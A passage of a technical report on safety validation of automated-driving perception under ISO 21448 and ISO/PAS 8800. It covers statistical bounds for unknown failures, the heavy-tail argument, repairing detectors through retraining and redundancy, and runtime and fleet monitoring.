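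The framework is good at producing difficult layouts, but the simulation can't establish everything the label implies. Some of the violations are not clearly hazardous, because the constraints include limits on time and on wrong tiles. Hodge and colleagues assume that running out of time is a safety risk because a stuck robot may move back and forth and hit something. That may be right for their robot, but a car that waits too long at a junction may be safe even though it has failed at its task.

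It is also doubtful that the scenarios were unknown. The language model was instructed to produce complex obstacle patterns and walls aimed at likely weaknesses, and the paper gives "dense obstacle clusters" as an example of what can be requested in a prompt. Anyone who asks for dense clusters has already identified them as a potential triggering condition. The training also gave reason to expect problems, since its obstacles were all the same small size, while those in the tests could be three times as large. Some layouts exceeded the limit of ten movable obstacles, so they lay outside the conditions specified for the test.

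"Known Safe" is the more dangerous label because fifty runs without a violation are still compatible with a failure rate of almost 6% per run, as explained below. The runs also cover only one layout in one simulator. Hodge and colleagues acknowledge the gap between simulation and reality and say they have no absolute measure of coverage.

The failed layouts that the framework finds can fairly be called candidates for area 3. To confirm that a layout belongs there, engineers would have to check that it lies within the operational design domain, that the real machine also fails in it, that the failure can hurt someone, and that nobody had already listed the condition. They would also need to know which feature of the layout causes the failure. Hodge and colleagues partly address this by grouping the written descriptions of failed layouts to find common themes, and they leave the remaining work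 to safety engineers.

The literature review by Patel and colleagues also describes search methods, including one based on genetic algorithms, as addressing unknown scenarios. Kodiak, a developer of self-driving lorries, goes further and describes its search tool as part of an engine for "collapsing the unknown hazardous quadrant". To support that claim, a company would have to estimate the risk in the quadrant before and after the search.

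### How long a car must drive without a failure

The simplest way to estimate unseen risk is to drive a long way and count hazardous events, whatever their cause. This method requires no list of conditions, so it suits area 3. ISO gives "no hazardous behaviour of the functionality during a Y hour endurance run" as an example of a validation target, and notes that the target depends on the market and the operating scenarios.

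To find Y, suppose that hazardous events happen independently and at a constant rate of *λ* per hour. The probability of seeing none in *T* hours is then

*P(no events) = e^(−λT)*

At a high rate, an uneventful test would be a remarkable piece of luck. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that luck has a probability of only 5%:

*e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T*

After 1,000 hours without an event, the upper limit on the event rate is about 3 per 1,000 hours. To show a rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour, the developer needs 3 / 10⁻⁸ hours, or 300 million hours, without an event. A thousand cars driving day and night would take about 34 years to cover that time.

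Betschinske and colleagues report the same formula from Annex C.3 of ISO 21448, where it gives a distance instead of a time. They also note that the standard does not prescribe a confidence level. The test takes 100 million hours at 63% confidence, but 300 million at 95% and 460 million at 99%.

A car with a rate of 10⁻⁸ or worse would pass the test at most 5% of the time, but this does not mean that a car that passes has a 95% probability of being good enough. A good car can also fail. One that is twice as safe as required has only a 22% chance of completing the 300 million hours without an event, and one ten times as safe has a 74% chance.

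If an event does occur, the team cannot keep extending the test until the results improve, because every extension gives an unsafe car another chance to pass. The team can decide in advance to tolerate one event, but then it needs about 474 million hours. If it changes the software after a failure, it is testing a different system, and it can count the earlier hours only as far as it can justify doing so. Replaying old recordings, as BMW does with its track tests, helps when only the software changes, but Betschinske and colleagues found no established way to reuse recordings after a change of sensors.

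The test hours must also resemble real use. A fleet that drives mostly in dry weather provides little evidence about rain, however many hours it drives. The formula gives every hour the same weight, so route planners have to make sure the cars meet each condition about as often as customers will.

Developers can reduce the driving needed in several ways. One is to set the target for the hazardous behaviour rather than the harm. If one in 100 needless emergency brakings leads to a collision (an illustrative figure), a limit of 10⁻⁸ collisions per hour allows 10⁻⁶ needless brakings per hour, and three million hours of driving are enough. This works only if the one-in-100 figure also holds for undiscovered causes of braking.

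Another way to shorten the test is to change the statistics. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a distribution that expresses what the developer believes about the rate before the test. With a flat prior, an uneventful test must still last 300 million hours. Jeffreys' prior, another common choice, gives more weight to rates near zero, so 192 million hours are enough. Betschinske and colleagues recommend the flat prior unless the developer has a good reason for another, which seems right, since an assumption alone should not shorten the test by 108 million hours.

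Extreme value analysis uses near misses to estimate how often collisions would happen. In studies that Betschinske and colleagues review, it gave results consistent with traffic statistics and needed much less driving, but the estimates depended heavily on how the analysts measured a near miss. It may also work poorly for a detector that detects nearly everyone but occasionally fails to detect someone at all, because ordinary near misses might give no sign of that failure.

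Betschinske and colleagues assessed ten approaches and concluded that none can fully replace road testing. This negative conclusion is more credible because a subsidiary of the car-parts supplier Continental, which would benefit from shorter tests, funded the research. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 which suggests that level 3 systems need about as much road driving as current level 2 systems. That amount is affordable, but applying the formula to the stricter limits of a level 3 car cannot produce it.

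### Estimating the chance of a new kind of failure

Counting events gives an overall rate but does not show how much of the risk comes from conditions the team has never seen. For this, statisticians use an estimate that I. J. Good published in 1953, now known as Good–Turing. It was meant for questions such as how likely the next animal caught is to belong to a new species. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives it in this form:

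*chance that the next observation is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / number of observations*

Suppose that test cars drive 200,000 hours in ordinary traffic and their perception systems fail 200 times. The engineers sort the failures by triggering condition (all figures are illustrative):

| Condition | Failures |
|---|---|
| Low sun on a wet road | 90 |
| Spray from lorries | 60 |
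| Pedestrian partly hidden by a parked van | 40 |
| Ten other conditions, seen once each | 10 |

Ten types of condition each appear only once among 200 failures, so the chance that the next failure comes from a new condition is about 10 / 200, or 5%. The cars fail once in 1,000 hours, so they should have a failure from a new condition about once in 20,000 hours.

The formula can be justified by treating the 200 failures as if they had occurred in random order. The last failure was then new when it happened only if its condition appears nowhere else in the list. This is true of ten of the 200 failures, so the last one had a 5% chance of being new, and the next failure should have about the same chance.

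The estimate depends on how the engineers define a type. If six of the ten rare conditions involve odd clothing and the engineers merge them into "unusual clothing", only four types appear once, and the estimate falls to 2%. If they treat every failure as unique, it rises to 100%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, suggest a practical definition, under which a failure is new if the fixes for earlier failures would not have prevented it. This suits ISO 21448 well because it ties novelty to what the developer still has to do.

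Li and colleagues study AI agents, such as programs that write code, and they solve a problem that also troubles car makers. Testers want to look at the results as they arrive and stop when the risk is low enough, which ordinary confidence limits do not allow. The new method keeps a score for each limit *u* that the testers might want to prove. After every session it multiplies the score by

*1 + λ(u − z)*

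where *z* is 1 if the session revealed a new kind of failure and 0 if it did not. Here *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strongly one session counts. As long as the true chance of a new failure is at least *u*, the score does not grow on average, and it has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When it reaches 20, the testers can stop. (The full method averages over many values of *λ* and many starting points.)

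In a trial on about 5,000 recorded sessions with coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories, the method needed about 3,000 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new failure was below 10%. The rates that matter for cars are far lower. Li and colleagues also warn that no sampling method can limit the expected harm from unseen failures if an extremely rare one can do unlimited harm.

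*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the same idea from situations that never appear in the data to those that appear less often than a chosen minimum. This is sensible for a detector, since a single picture of a road worker in reflective strips is little evidence of how well it handles such people.

### Why a search tool's failures do not fit either formula

Both formulas assume that the observations come from real driving or a source that matches it. A test generator violates this assumption by design, so its failures per simulated hour are not a failure rate for the road. A team also cannot treat 1,000 simulated hours without a failure as 1,000 such hours on the road, because the search may have covered only a small part of the situations that occur there.

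The Good–Turing estimate of unseen risk can fall misleadingly when testing keeps producing similar failures. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 failures, of which 990 are variations on low sun and the other ten each come from a different condition seen only once. The formula gives 1%. If the generator then produces 9,000 more low-sun failures, the formula gives 0.1%. The estimate has fallen by 90%, although the team has learned nothing about any other condition.

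Testers can correct for unequal sampling if they know how often each condition occurs in real driving and in the test. Importance sampling weights each result by the probability of its conditions in real driving divided by their probability in the test. Suppose that low sun makes up 0.5% of real encounters with pedestrians but 50% of 10,000 simulated ones. If the detector fails in 50 of the 5,000 low-sun tests and in no others, the raw failure rate is 0.5%. Each low-sun test has a weight of 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, so the corrected rate is 50 × 0.01 / 10,000, or 0.005%.

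Li and colleagues' own bound requires that this ratio be known and never exceed a fixed limit. An adaptive search rarely meets this requirement because its designers do not know how likely it was to try a given scenario. The correction also fails for scenarios the tool cannot produce. If a generator varies fog, sun and walking speed but not clothing, it never produces reflective strips, and weighting the results cannot correct for their absence.

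DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* argues for concentrating tests on rare, informative cases while still estimating how likely those cases are in normal operation. Its example is a car following another that brakes suddenly, where most combinations of distance and speed are uninformative. This approach is promising when a few measurable quantities can describe the situation. Betschinske and colleagues found no one who had used importance sampling for whole test routes, and they doubt that anyone can describe a route's roads, weather and traffic well enough to calculate the weights.

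A failure found by a search tool is still useful evidence, because a single confirmed case disproves the claim that the detector handles every pedestrian in fog. Failures also give engineers conditions to look for in recorded drives, where they can measure how often those conditions occur. By drawing new tests at random within one condition, the team can estimate the detector's failure rate there, which is one of the factors in the low-sun calculation. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, since the car may be good or the search may be weak. It can help to plant a known weakness in the system and check whether the tool finds it.

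### The heavy-tail argument

Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that testing and fixing may never reduce the unseen risk enough. In a set of slides, Koopman (2018) compares two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles. Both are tested for a billion miles, and their developers then fix every surprise they saw.

| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
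|---|---|---|
| How often each kind occurs | Once in 100 million miles | Once in 100 billion miles |
| Kinds seen during the test | All, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after the fixes | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

With 100,000 kinds of problem, the developers fix about a thousand and the car is hardly any safer. A distribution has a heavy tail when very rare types together make up a large share of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, concludes that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach safety by driving, failing and fixing. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman compares a severe crash to winning a lottery in reverse. A sample of tickets is unlikely to include the grand prize, but the prize still matters.

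The Good–Turing estimate can distinguish the two cars, although a simple count cannot, because each has about 1,000 surprises during the test. For the car with 100 kinds of surprise, almost every kind appears several times, and the estimated chance that the next surprise is new is close to zero. For the car with 100,000 kinds, nearly all the surprises are of kinds that appear only once, and the estimated chance is about 99%. A developer can therefore judge whether the tail is heavy by looking at how often failures from ordinary driving repeat, provided it has enough of them and sorts them consistently.

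Koopman's figures are invented, and the slide about the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". Industry opinion supports the same view but is not a measurement. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Ed Olson, who runs the self-driving company May Mobility, illustrates such edge cases with a disco ball, and describes them as a remaining barrier to the wide use of driverless cars.

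One reply to Koopman's arithmetic, which removes one kind of surprise per fix, is that a fix can cover more than the case that prompted it. For example, a car that brakes for any solid object in its lane does not need to recognise a disco ball. To illustrate, if each fix covered 50 related kinds without overlap, a thousand fixes would remove half of the 100,000 kinds and double the distance between surprises. The blog post supports part of this reply, since it recommends generalising from observed data to whole classes of unusual situations. How far a fix to a neural network generalises is an open question, especially if the network lacks robustness.

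Supporters of active search, such as Kodiak, reply that a tool can look for rare conditions without billions of miles of driving. This helps find combinations of factors that the designers made variable, but is less useful for objects that nobody put into the simulator, which may account for much of the tail of rare conditions.

The argument also does not show that a heavy-tailed risk is unacceptable. Koopman's two cars are equally dangerous before the fixes, and both would pass if one surprise in a million miles met the acceptance criterion. But with a heavy tail, developers can no longer expect more testing to make a car steadily safer. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, criticise industry standards for concentrating on specifically identified hazards when driverless cars operate in an open world. Clause 11 of ISO 21448 partly addresses this criticism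 by covering unknown scenarios, but a developer still has to quantify them.

### Adding the unseen risk to the known risk

In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) found that ISO 21448's clauses on risk evaluation and validation strategy never require developers to quantify risk, although most of the acceptance principles the standard suggests are quantitative. They also criticised its worked example of a validation target because it considers only one hazardous behaviour, when several can lead to the same harm. The example also uses field data for the chance of meeting a dangerous situation, although this chance can depend on the car. A system that prefers motorways, for instance, will follow more lorries.

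Their alternative adds up the risk over every known combination of a triggering condition *T*, a hazardous behaviour *B* and a hazardous event *E* that can lead to the harm *H*:

*P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)*

Each vertical bar means "given". The low-sun calculation is roughly one term of this sum. The sum is an upper limit because it counts harm that involves two conditions at once twice. But Putze and colleagues assume that harm arises only from identified combinations, so the formula covers area 2 but not area 3.

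A developer could complete the sum by using the zero-failure bound for unlisted conditions. Suppose the criterion is 10⁻⁷ hazardous events per hour and the known conditions account for 4 × 10⁻⁸ (illustrative figures). That leaves 6 × 10⁻⁸ for everything else. Showing that the rate is within this limit would take 50 million hours of representative driving without a hazardous event from an unlisted condition. The team would have to fix the list before the drive so that it could not add the cause of an event afterwards and count it as known.

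Later work mostly makes the known part more precise. Abbaspour and colleagues divide the overall criterion into validation targets for classes of scenarios, each with its own coverage and statistical confidence. Test teams then know what to do, but a scenario that fits none of the classes has no target.

*When and How Severely* (2026) sets limits for a driving model under sensor noise. A scenario passes if the noise stays below that scenario's limit and serious errors in the planned path are rare enough. A single noise limit for all six scenarios was too strict for four of them. The paper leaves open how to derive "rare enough" from the risk that society accepts, and the testers chose the condition, sensor noise, in advance.

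*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* reviews earlier work on performance targets and reports that none of it examines whether a target met under one condition is also met under another. Evidence that targets carry over in this way would help with area 3, because a developer could argue that a detector tested in rain, fog and spray will probably cope with an unlisted disturbance. Without it, good results in known conditions provide little evidence about unknown ones, and the estimate for those has to come from representative driving.

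## Correcting the failure by changing the system

When the risk from a triggering condition exceeds the acceptance criterion, the developer has to reduce it. ISO lists four kinds of measure in clause 8.3 of ISO 21448. The examples below apply them to a level 3 car whose detector misses pedestrians when the sun is low and the road is wet.

| Measure | Clause | What the developer might do |
|---|---|---|
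| System modification | 8.3.2 | Retrain the detector, or add a sensor that glare does not affect |
| Functional restrictions | 8.3.3 | Make the car drive more slowly in this condition, or not at all |
| Handing over authority | 8.3.4 | Have the car ask the driver to take over before the glare becomes severe |
| Addressing reasonably foreseeable misuse | 8.3.5 | Have the car check that the driver is awake and able to take over |

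Only system modification can remove the weakness. The other measures leave it in place and make it less likely to cause harm.

One triggering condition may need several measures. In *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, Conrad and Schildbach (2024) applied ISO 21448 to a trajectory planner for German motorways, which repeatedly computes the car's path for the next six seconds. A sudden loss of grip on water, ice or oil can leave this planner without any collision-free path. In response, they raised the lowest permitted air temperature from −20 °C to +4 °C, required the car's other systems to estimate grip cautiously, and had the planner steer around small patches of water within its lane. They did not simulate the revised design, so the paper is a good example of how to assign measures but not evidence that these measures are sufficient.

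### Matching the fix to the cause

If a car does not brake for a road worker in reflective strips, the right repair depends on the cause:

| Cause | Correction |
|---|---|
| The training images show nobody dressed this way | Collect or generate such images and retrain |
| No requirement covers such clothing | Add the requirement, then derive training data and tests from it |
| The camera records too little detail in the dark | Fit a better camera or another kind of sensor |
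| The detector misses the worker and nothing else in the car compensates | Add a redundant element |

Engineers can waste months on a repair that addresses the wrong cause. For example, if fog has completely hidden a pedestrian from the camera, training on more foggy images cannot restore the lost detail and may cause the network to detect pedestrians where none are visible.

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of failures before retraining. They studied two networks, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, that turn camera images into a planned path. In simulated encounters with stationary, oncoming and crossing vehicles, SparseDrive collided in 28.0% of cases and DiffusionDrive in 37.5%. The network had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of the collisions. More pictures of vehicles would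 therefore have trained the wrong part of the network, so they left perception unchanged and retrained only the planning layers.

Their diagnosis depends on how they define detection. They counted a vehicle as detected if the network found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. When they raised the threshold to 70%, the share of DiffusionDrive's collisions that were with a detected vehicle fell to 89%, which still supports the same repair.

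Software is not yet good at finding the cause of a failure by itself. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) tested a driving model on 1,996 real clips with seven kinds of disturbance, such as darkness and blur. A learned diagnosis was right about 30% of the time, no better than always giving the most common answer. A team will usually still need controlled experiments to find the cause.

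Some failures come from missing requirements rather than from training. Conrad and Schildbach found that their planner could not form a rescue lane, the gap that German drivers leave for ambulances in a traffic jam, because nobody had specified that it should. They added a driving mode for this and required the car's other systems to detect the jam. They also found cases that they could solve only by extending the vehicle's architecture, for example with more sensors.

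### Filling a gap in the data

The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 covers architectural and development measures in clause 10 and data in clause 11. Annex G adds guidance on redundancy, out-of-distribution data, data augmentation and changes to a trained model, but it is informative and sets no requirements. ISO explains in the introduction that AI applications vary too much, and the field changes too fast, for detailed requirements.

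According to Priyadershi and colleagues, clause 11 calls for developers to identify insufficiencies in their datasets and to trace dataset requirements. They take this to include finding out which triggering conditions are underrepresented, but acknowledge that other readings are possible. ISO's dataset life cycle runs from safety analysis through requirements, design and implementation to verification, validation and maintenance. For the reflective strips, a team could apply it as follows:

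1. It establishes that the training data contain no people wearing such strips.
2. It writes a data requirement, for example 2,000 images of different people in strips, at night, 10 to 80 metres away (illustrative figures).
3. It collects or generates the images and labels them.
4. It checks the images and labels against the requirement.
5. It retrains the network and records which images address which triggering condition.

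Many companies use a faster loop, which *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) calls a data flywheel. Software flags wrong predictions from cars in use, annotators relabel them, and engineers retrain and redeploy the network. This finds examples efficiently, but without a written data requirement nobody can tell when there are enough. The paper also describes planning test drives to cover the required conditions jointly in as few kilometres as possible. Joint coverage matters because a dataset with pictures of low sun and pictures of wet roads may not include any of low sun on a wet road.

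Synthetic images can help a network detect rare objects. In *SynthDrive* (2025), adding 20% synthetic data raised a detector's score for motorcycles by 4.0% and its average score over all classes by 2.1%.

### What retraining achieved

In *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure*, Ilyas, Mütze and colleagues (2026) retrained object detectors with one extra class for any object outside the known classes. To make the training images, they used an image generator to add unusual things, such as penguins, to street scenes, either on the open road or in place of ordinary objects. A second program checked each result and corrected its label. They then tested the retrained detectors on photographs of real obstacles.

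The table gives one detector's average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards finding objects and penalises false detections.

| Synthetic images used | Real obstacles, RoadObstacle test | Real obstacles, LostAndFound test | Ordinary road users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 5.2 | 40.4 |
| A quarter | 46.4 | 29.9 | 40.0 |
| All | 48.7 | 32.2 | 38.7 |

Using a quarter of the images brought most of the gain with almost no loss on ordinary road users. Using all of them lowered the detector's score on ordinary road users by 1.7 points. In a breakdown by class, the score fell by 3.5 points for bicycles and 0.9 for pedestrians. Bicycles were rare in the data, and the generator had painted over some of them. Buses were also rare, but the generator had not replaced any of them, and their score fell by only 0.7 points.

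Ilyas and colleagues checked whether the gain depended on having seen the same kinds of object by removing from the training images the 20 object types that also occurred in the tests. This detector lost at most 1.5 points. A second detector lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but lost 4.1 when they removed 20 types that did not occur in the tests. The variety of training objects therefore seems to matter more than an exact match with the test objects, which is encouraging for a team that cannot list every strange object in advance.

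Finding more obstacles can also mean more false detections. On RoadObstacle, the retrained detector found 474 of 557 obstacles, up from 142, but its false detections rose from 144 to 471. On two other tests, false detections fell. In a car, some of the extra false detections could cause needless braking, so the team would have to assess that hazard too.

Labels need as much care as images. The generator sometimes painted a new car instead of something unusual. When Ilyas and colleagues restored the labels in 1,307 such cases, the detector's score for cars rose from 51.0 to 54.7.

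Seyam and colleagues needed only 50 generated scenes to retrain each driving network. A program searched for movements that would bring another vehicle into the network's planned path, then calculated a safe escape for the network to learn. It rejected the 15% of scenes that offered no escape. For retraining, the researchers mixed the remaining scenes with ordinary driving. The table compares this approach with adding other kinds of scenes.

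| Scenes added | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery from small deviations, with no dangerous vehicle | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Scenes generated against the other network | 15.7% | 30.8% |
| Scenes generated against the same network | 12.2% | 19.2% |

The gain carried over to scenes that a different kind of image generator had produced from separate recordings. Collision rates in ordinary driving hardly changed. This is good evidence that training on a small, targeted set of failures can produce improvements that generalize. But the retrained networks still collided in 12% to 19% of the dangerous encounters, and the training scenes included no pedestrians or cyclists.

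DiffusionDrive improved only about a third as much when trained on scenes that exploited SparseDrive's weaknesses. Scenes where one network fails may therefore be much less useful for training another, including its own successor.

### Redundancy as a correction

If retraining cannot make a detector good enough, the developer can add an element that compensates for its failures. In the low-sun example, glare also weakened the existing safeguards, and the rate of hazardous events was 10⁻⁷ per hour, 100 times the limit. Suppose the developer adds a thermal camera, which records heat instead of visible light, and it fails in 1 of every 100 cases where everything else has failed (an illustrative figure). The rate falls to 10⁻⁹ per hour, which just meets the limit, even though the detector still misses as many people as before.

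That calculation works only if the new sensor still detects people when the others do not. A second network trained on the same images would probably fail in many of the same cases as the first. Conrad and Schildbach added a back-up planner for when the main planner finds no acceptable path. Both planners use the same mathematical method and might fail together, so it makes sense that Conrad and Schildbach also require an independent emergency planner. They leave safe switching between the main and back-up planners to further research.

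Redundancy can also increase false alarms. If either of two sensors can trigger emergency braking, the car brakes for each sensor's false detections. Requiring both to agree reduces false alarms, but the car then fails to brake whenever either sensor misses a pedestrian.

### Testing the repair on fresh instances

A retrained network may pass on all the images it originally failed because it has memorised them. DiffusionDrive has 92 million parameters, so it could fit a few hundred images without learning what they have in common. A detector might learn to associate a certain shopfront with a pedestrian and still miss the same person on the next street. The functional insufficiency would then remain, and the team could no longer use the images that revealed it to test for it.

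*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) shows that tests on familiar scenarios can be misleading. It uses 100 pairs of simulated routes with the same location and traffic. One route in each pair has a standard scenario, and the other changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. Across seven learned driving models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the changed routes. Four of the better models went from nearly perfect scores to zero when a wall, usually printed with a picture of a road, blocked the way. The paper does not test repairs, but its paired routes would be well suited to testing one, because they show whether success depends on details that should not matter.

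A sound test of a repair could follow these steps:

1. Before retraining, the team divides its examples of the condition into a repair set, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set. It keeps all frames from one drive in the same set, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical.
2. It varies the people, backgrounds and severity of the condition in the test set, and includes examples from another source, such as a test track.
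3. It runs the test generator again on the retrained network, whose weaknesses may have moved.
4. If the network fails and the team retrains it on those failures, it collects a new test set.

The number of fresh examples the team needs depends on the claim. About 10,000 encounters without a miss give an estimated miss rate of 1 in 10,000, but the team needs about 30,000 such encounters to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher.

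A lower collision rate after retraining is stronger evidence of safety than a planned path closer to the recorded one. In *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), training on generated hazards reduced a driving agent's collision rate by 3.1% on unseen simulated routes. On real images, it brought the agent's planned path 21.7% closer to the recorded one. In Seyam and colleagues' experiments, one set of added scenes brought DiffusionDrive's path closest to the recorded path in a test on stored scenes. But when the network had to drive, it collided in 38.8% of encounters, slightly more than before retraining.

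### New failures after retraining

Retraining can break things that used to work, called regressions, because a network uses many of the same weights for different inputs. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 ways of repairing image classifiers. The methods that corrected the most errors also tended to cause the most regressions. One method corrected 36.49% of the errors but caused regressions on 12.39% of the test images.

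Overall accuracy can rise even when retraining introduces dangerous new errors. Suppose a network classifies 9,000 of 10,000 test images correctly, and retraining corrects 300 of its errors but introduces 250 new ones. Accuracy rises from 90% to 90.5%, but if the new errors are on images of cyclists and the corrected ones were on images of parked cars, the vehicle has probably become more dangerous.

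In a study by You and colleagues, a method corrected more than 5% of the errors without reducing accuracy in only 11 of 63 cases. One method, which retrains networks on representative failing images, made them consistently less robust to small disturbances, a finding directly relevant to test generators. The study used classifiers of digits, faces and everyday objects, so the percentages do not apply to a modern pedestrian detector, but the trade-off very likely does.

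A repair that must avoid every regression can end up correcting almost nothing. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes repairing a classifier of car images at Fujitsu by changing a small number of weights instead of retraining the whole network. When the researchers repaired its errors on partly hidden cars, they could preserve overall accuracy, but the network got some images wrong that it had previously classified correctly. When they tried to prevent all such regressions on both training and test data, they often corrected only one image or none. They conclude that guaranteeing no regressions on unseen data is difficult.

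A developer should therefore set limits for each important condition and type of road user, and judge regressions by the risk they bring. You et al. reduced side effects by combining the outputs of the old and repaired networks, but a car would need enough computing power to run both.

### Renewing the evidence

After a modification, ISO 21448 sends the developer back to specification and design (clause 8.4), and much of the later evidence needs another look. The standard's clause titles suggest the following division, although how much to repeat is a matter of judgement:

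| Evidence | After retraining the detector | After adding a sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards and acceptance criteria (clause 6) | Usually still valid if the function and ODD are the same | Check for new hazardous behaviour, such as needless braking |
| Potential triggering conditions (clause 7) | Search again, starting from the old list | Add conditions that affect the new sensor |
| Known scenarios (clause 10) | Repeat the tests, replaying old recordings where possible | Make new recordings |
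| Unknown scenarios (clause 11) | Justify any earlier driving hours that still count | Expect to repeat much of the driving |
| Achievement of SOTIF (clause 12) | Evaluate again | Evaluate again |

For cars already on the road, clause 14.8.3 of the ISO/PAS 8800 draft groups retraining with revalidation, reapproval and redeployment. An overnight retraining run can therefore lead to months of other work. This gives developers a good reason to combine several corrections in one release, but customers then drive for longer with a known weakness, and their cars may need other protection in the meantime.

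## Monitoring in the vehicle and across the fleet

A developer that knows its cars miss pedestrians in low sun on wet roads may need months to retrain and revalidate the detector. It may plan to monitor the problem in the meantime, but engineers use "monitoring" for two different activities. A runtime monitor is a component in the car that detects suspect inputs or conditions and prompts a safer response during the drive. Field monitoring means collecting and assessing evidence from cars in use, usually after the drive.

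Unlike fleet monitoring, a runtime monitor can reduce the risk on the drive where the failure happens. In the low-sun example, before the developer added a thermal camera, hazardous events occurred at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, against a limit of 10⁻⁹. If a million cars each drive 400 hours a year (illustrative figures), the fleet has about 40 such events a year, while the criterion allows 0.4. Perfect fleet monitoring would record all 40 but prevent none. The records might prompt a repair that reduces the risk, but until it arrived the cars would run at 100 times the limit. Fleet monitoring therefore does not mitigate a risk that the developer already knows is unacceptable.

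Field monitoring is the right choice when the developer has good evidence that the risk is acceptable, but the evidence rests on assumptions that could prove wrong. The August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has separate headings in clause 14 for technical safety measures (14.6.2) and field data collection (14.7).

### Score, threshold and response

Many runtime monitors reduce each input to a single number and compare it with a limit. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks*, describe a simple version for a network that sorts images into classes:

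1. The network produces a number *vⱼ* for each class *j*.
2. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1: *Pⱼ = e^(vⱼ) / Σ e^(vᵢ)*.
3. The anomaly score is 1 minus the largest probability.
4. The monitor accepts the input if the score is below a threshold and rejects it otherwise.

Suppose the network's numbers for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "pole" are 4, 1 and 0. The largest probability is 94%, so the score is 0.06. With 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, the largest probability is only 40% and the score is 0.60. A threshold of 0.3 would accept the first image and reject the second. (All these figures are illustrative.)

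Lowering the threshold catches more bad inputs but also rejects more good ones. Henriksson and colleagues tested three monitors on four classifiers of small photographs, using images from other collections as outliers. When they set the threshold to catch 95% of the outliers from one collection of everyday photographs, the monitors also rejected between 46% and 72% of the normal images. If a car's monitor rejected ordinary camera images at similar rates and the car slowed down each time, the car would be useless.

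For random coloured noise, which should have been easier to catch, the share of normal images rejected at the same 95% setting ranged from 0.5% to almost 100%, depending on the network and the monitor. For one network, all three monitors tended to give noise a lower anomaly score than real photographs. These networks are small and old, so the percentages do not carry over to a modern pedestrian detector. But the spread is a good reason to retest a monitor whenever the network it monitors changes, including after retraining.

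An alarm protects people only if the car responds to it. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) lists the main options: a controlled stop, a switch to a back-up component, or a reduced mode in which the car slows down, leaves a longer gap and alerts the driver.

Each response needs time. As an illustration, suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h when glare hides a pedestrian 40 metres ahead. Stopping at 5 m/s² takes about 19 metres, which leaves 1.5 seconds for the monitor to raise the alarm and the brakes to engage. At 30 km/h, there would be 4 seconds. Slowing down when the glare begins is therefore more useful than raising an alarm when the pedestrian disappears. A driver who has looked away also can't be expected to take over in 1.5 seconds.

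The risk that remains with a monitor is roughly

*remaining risk = original risk × (1 − detection rate × P(response works in time))*

To bring 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻⁹, the product in the brackets must reach 99%. A monitor that detects 90% of the dangerous encounters leaves at least 10⁻⁸, ten times the limit, even if the response never fails. As with the other safeguards, the relevant detection rate is for encounters where everything else has failed. The formula does not include any new danger from false alarms.

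### Unusual inputs, probable errors and departures from the ODD

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they are meant to detect. An ODD monitor checks whether the car is still within the conditions specified for it. An out-of-distribution monitor looks for inputs that differ from the training data. An out-of-model-scope monitor looks for inputs on which the monitored network is likely to be wrong. The table shows what an ideal monitor of each kind would do in the earlier example of a level 4 car specified for city streets without snow.

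| Situation | ODD monitor | Out-of-distribution monitor | Out-of-model-scope monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow begins, and the detector still finds everyone | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| A cyclist holds an open umbrella, and the detector finds the cyclist | No alarm | Alarm | No alarm |
| The detector misses a road worker in reflective strips | No alarm | Alarm | Alarm |
| The detector misses a person in a dark coat, though the training data has many similar images | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm |

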